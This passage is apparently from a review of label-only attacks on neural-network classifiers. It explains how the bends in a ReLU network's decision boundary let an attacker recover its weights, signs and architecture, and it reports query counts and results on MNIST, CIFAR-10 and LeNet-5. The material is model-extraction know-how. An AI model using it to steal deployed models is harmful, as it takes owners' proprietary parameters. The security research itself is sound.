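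Garcia and colleagues checked this in a simple model with two classes. Each class is a cloud of points around its own center, and the noise grows with the fourth root of the dimension $d$. For values of $d$ from 5 to about 2,000, the average mutual information per dimension was higher when $d$ was small. But the total is the sum over all dimensions, so it can rise while the average falls. They also acknowledge that the inequality sets only an upper limit on what the attacker learns. Raising that limit doesn't guarantee that the attacker learns more.

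Their experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet fit the hypothesis. Attacks that searched fewer dimensions produced images up to ten times closer to the manifold, and one variant doubled the success rate of attacks such as HopSkipJumpAttack. Nobody can compute the true distance to the manifold, so they used two measures of how much the altered images differ from natural ones. Coarse patterns produce smooth perturbations, which may score well on these measures even if the attacker has learned nothing about the training data. The experiments therefore show that coarse searches give more natural-looking adversarial examples, but are weaker evidence that the labels leak information about the training data.

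### How bends in the boundary reveal weights

The most detailed information anyone has extracted from labels is the network's parameters. The attacks that recover them apply to ReLU networks, whose hidden neurons each compute $\max(0,\ w \cdot x + b)$. A neuron is active when $w \cdot x + b$ is positive and outputs zero otherwise. As long as no neuron switches between these states, the network is a linear function plus a constant, so its decision boundary is flat. The boundary usually bends where a neuron switches.

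A small network with two inputs shows what an attacker can learn from the bends. Let its margin be

$$S(x) = |x_1| + \max(0,\ x_1 + 2x_2 - 2) - 4.$$

The first term is the sum of two neurons, $\max(0, x_1)$ and $\max(0, -x_1)$, so the network has three neurons in total. Its decision boundary runs up the line $x_1 = 4$ to (4, −1), then diagonally to (0, 3). From there it runs horizontally to (−4, 3) and then down the line $x_1 = -4$.

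The outer bends, (4, −1) and (−4, 3), both lie on the line $x_1 + 2x_2 = 2$, where the third neuron switches. An attacker who finds these two points and knows they belong to the same neuron can draw the line through them and read off the weights (1, 2) and the bias −2, up to a common factor. The next layer can compensate for the size of this factor, but its sign matters because it determines on which side of the line the neuron is active. Cryptographers use the term "signature" for a neuron's weights up to sign.

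With only two inputs, any two bends lie on some line, so the attacker can't tell which bends come from the same neuron. With $d > 2$ inputs, each bend is a flat crease of $d - 2$ dimensions, and the points where a neuron switches form a flat surface of $d - 1$ dimensions. Two creases from the same neuron fit into one such surface, but creases from different neurons normally don't. The attacker can therefore test whether two creases share a neuron by calculating the rank of a matrix, without further queries.

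A single bend isn't enough to determine the sign of a neuron's weights. At (4, −1), the boundary's normal is proportional to (1, 0) below the bend and (2, 2) above it. The change could come from a neuron with weights (1, 2) that is active above, since $(1, 0) + (1, 2) = (2, 2)$, or from one with weights (−1, −2) that is active below, since $(2, 2) + (-1, -2) = (1, 0)$. The sign can be determined from the other neurons, whose weights are (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Without the third neuron, they can produce only a horizontal normal. The normal below the bend is horizontal, so the third neuron must be inactive there.

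After recovering the first layer, the attacker can calculate its outputs for any image and treat them as the inputs to the second layer. The creases of the second layer's neurons look bent in the original image space but are flat in the space of first-layer outputs. The attacker then repeats the procedure layer by layer.

### From exponential to polynomial time

Cryptographers took up the problem because a neural network, like a block cipher, alternates secret linear steps with publicly known nonlinear ones. Earlier attacks required the raw logits, whose slope changes wherever a neuron switches on or off. With labels alone, the attacker can detect a switch only on the decision boundary.

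*Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, Asiacrypt 2024) presented the first such attack using labels. It applies to networks with a single output, where the label shows only whether the output is positive. In theory, it recovers the whole output function up to a positive constant. This constant is the unknown multiplier from the start of this section, but knowing the architecture has reduced it to one number for all inputs. A single leaked probability would determine it. For example, if the service once reported 88.1 percent for an image, the true output for that image is 2. If the extracted network gives 0.5, the attacker multiplies all of that network's outputs by 4.

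The attack's running time grows roughly as $n\,2^{n^2 + n + k}$ for $n$ neurons in $k$ hidden layers. With two hidden layers, this is about 17 million steps for four neurons and $1.5 \times 10^{23}$ for eight. The largest networks in the experiments had about 100,000 parameters but very few neurons, each with many inputs.

*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024; Eurocrypt 2025) replaced the exhaustive search for signs with measurements along the boundary. From a bend caused by one neuron, the attacker walks along the boundary in both directions until a neuron in a later layer switches. On the side where the neuron at the bend is active, each step changes its output, which affects the later layers, so the next switch tends to come sooner. The shorter walk counts as one vote for that neuron's sign.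 In tests, about 100 bends per neuron were enough in the first layer, but about 1,000 were needed in later layers.

Carlini and colleagues demonstrated the method on a CIFAR-10 network with 832 hidden neurons in four layers and 935,370 parameters. An exhaustive search for its signs would have taken about $2^{256}$ steps. But the demonstration was a proof of concept. They calculated the boundary's normals from the network's parameters, which a real attacker wouldn't know, instead of measuring them with queries, and they left out the time needed to sort the bends by neuron. They later added a demonstration that used only labels, on an artificial network with 32 inputs, three hidden layers of 32 neurons, and weights specially constructed to make the signs easier to find.

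### Neurons that almost never switch

A neuron that never switches produces no bends. Ito, Miura and Todo argued in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (October 2025) that this breaks the polynomial bound, which assumes that the attacker can find bends for every neuron with a reasonable number of queries. In their experiments on trained networks, some neurons in deeper layers switched so rarely that the number of queries needed to observe a switch grew exponentially with depth.

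If such a neuron is always inactive, its output is always zero, so the attacker can safely ignore it. If it is always active, it affects the later layers, and without its weights the attacker miscalculates the next layer's inputs and can't continue correctly. Carlini and colleagues had considered such neurons rare.

Ito and colleagues proposed recovering these weights from the next layer, a method they call cross-layer extraction. An always-active neuron computes $w \cdot x + b$. If a neuron in the next layer multiplies this output by $a$, its input contains the term $a(w \cdot x + b)$. The bends of the second neuron therefore reveal the product of $a$ and $w$, but not the two separately. This is enough to reproduce the network's labels as long as the first neuron stays active. Attackers may not recover the exact parameters, but they can move on to the next layer even if they never see the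 first neuron switch off.

### Extraction from labels alone

In September 2026, the same three researchers extracted trained networks from start to finish using only labels. Their main advance was a way to find signs without additional queries. The boundary's normal contains a multiple of a neuron's weight vector only on the neuron's active side. This multiple varies from bend to bend and can be positive or negative, so the cosine between the normal and the neuron's signature varies more widely on that side.

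The basic version works poorly in trained networks because earlier layers distort the directions and many neurons have similar weights. Ito and colleagues correct for both effects. Under their simplifying assumptions, the variance of the corrected cosine is three times as large on the active side, and about 45 bends give a reliable answer.

They tested this on a digit classifier with five hidden layers of 128 neurons, using 50 bends per neuron and exact values for everything except the signs. The new method got 506 of 510 signs right in layers 2 to 5. Walking along the boundary from the same bends got 337 right and did little better than guessing in the deepest layer. Checking which normals the other neurons could have produced, as in the two-input example, corrected the new method's four errors.

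For the full attack, they used smaller networks with 784 inputs, 10 classes, and four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons. They trained these on MNIST digits and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images. The attack recovered every neuron except those that were inactive on at least 99 percent of random inputs:

| Training images | Hidden layers | Queries | Labels in agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
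| MNIST | 4 | 5.3 billion | 98.477% |
| MNIST | 6 | 106 billion | 99.948% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 4 | 5.3 billion | 100.000% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 6 | 106 billion | 99.744% |

The last column compares the original and extracted networks on 100,000 Gaussian noise inputs. Agreement on pictures of digits or clothing could differ. For example, a neuron that is almost always inactive on noise might be active on many real images, and the extracted network would lack it.

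Nearly all the queries went into finding bends and measuring the boundary's normals on both sides, at about 265,000 queries per bend. The attacker measures each normal one input value at a time by binary search, much as Lowd and Meek did for a linear spam filter. These measurements must be precise because a small error in one layer carries over into all the later ones, whereas HopSkipJumpAttack can make progress with a rough estimate of the normal. For networks with about 14,000 parameters, the queries would take more than five years for four layers and about 112 years for six at the earlier rate limit of 1,800 requests a minute.

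Ito and colleagues also assume that, besides seeing labels, the attacker knows the number of layers and neurons, and that the network accepts any real numbers as inputs and calculates with high precision. A service that accepts only ordinary image files, with 256 brightness levels per value, would round away the tiny steps that the attack's measurements require.

### Faster sorting and larger networks

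Sorting the bends by neuron is quick in a network of width 16 but becomes a serious obstacle in wider ones. In August 2026, Chen, Tang and colleagues described a much faster method in *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*. Carlini and colleagues' test compares two bends by calculating the rank of a large matrix. The new method calculates an approximate signature for each bend and checks whether two signatures are nearly parallel, which takes only a simple product of two vectors. In one test with 2,000 bends, sorting took about one minute instead of an estimated 847 hours.

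With this speedup, Chen, Tang and colleagues tested the CIFAR-10 architecture that Carlini and colleagues had used. They recovered the first layer's signatures in 6.4 hours, compared with an estimated 94 years for the older method, and found 238 of the 256 signatures in the second layer. They still used the network's internals to find the bends, so the speedup removes one of the two main obstacles, computing time, but not the other, the number of queries.

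They also attacked LeNet-5, a small network for recognizing digits, using only its predicted labels. In its convolutional layers, many neurons apply the same small set of weights to different parts of the image, so bends from different neurons give information about the same weights. The attack recovered both convolutional layers in under 13 hours with about 2.1 billion queries. It was the first label-only attack on networks with max pooling, which keeps only the largest of several neighboring values.

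Some recent attacks do not assume that the attacker knows the network's architecture. In *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) infer the architecture of convolutional layers from the zeros in a recovered weight vector. A convolutional neuron has nonzero weights only for the part of the image it looks at, so the attacker can use their positions to work out the size of that part and how far it moves from one neuron to the next. The method found the correct architecture of these layers in every network tested, both with logits and with labels. For fully connected networks, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, recovered the architecture and parameters together, but they needed the raw logits.

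These attacks are still very far from extracting a large model. A network with a billion parameters is about 70,000 times as large as the ones that Ito and colleagues extracted, and many current models are much larger. Many large models also use smooth activation functions instead of ReLU, so their decision boundaries have no sharp bends to find. Language models take words or word fragments as input, which an attacker can't change in arbitrarily small steps.
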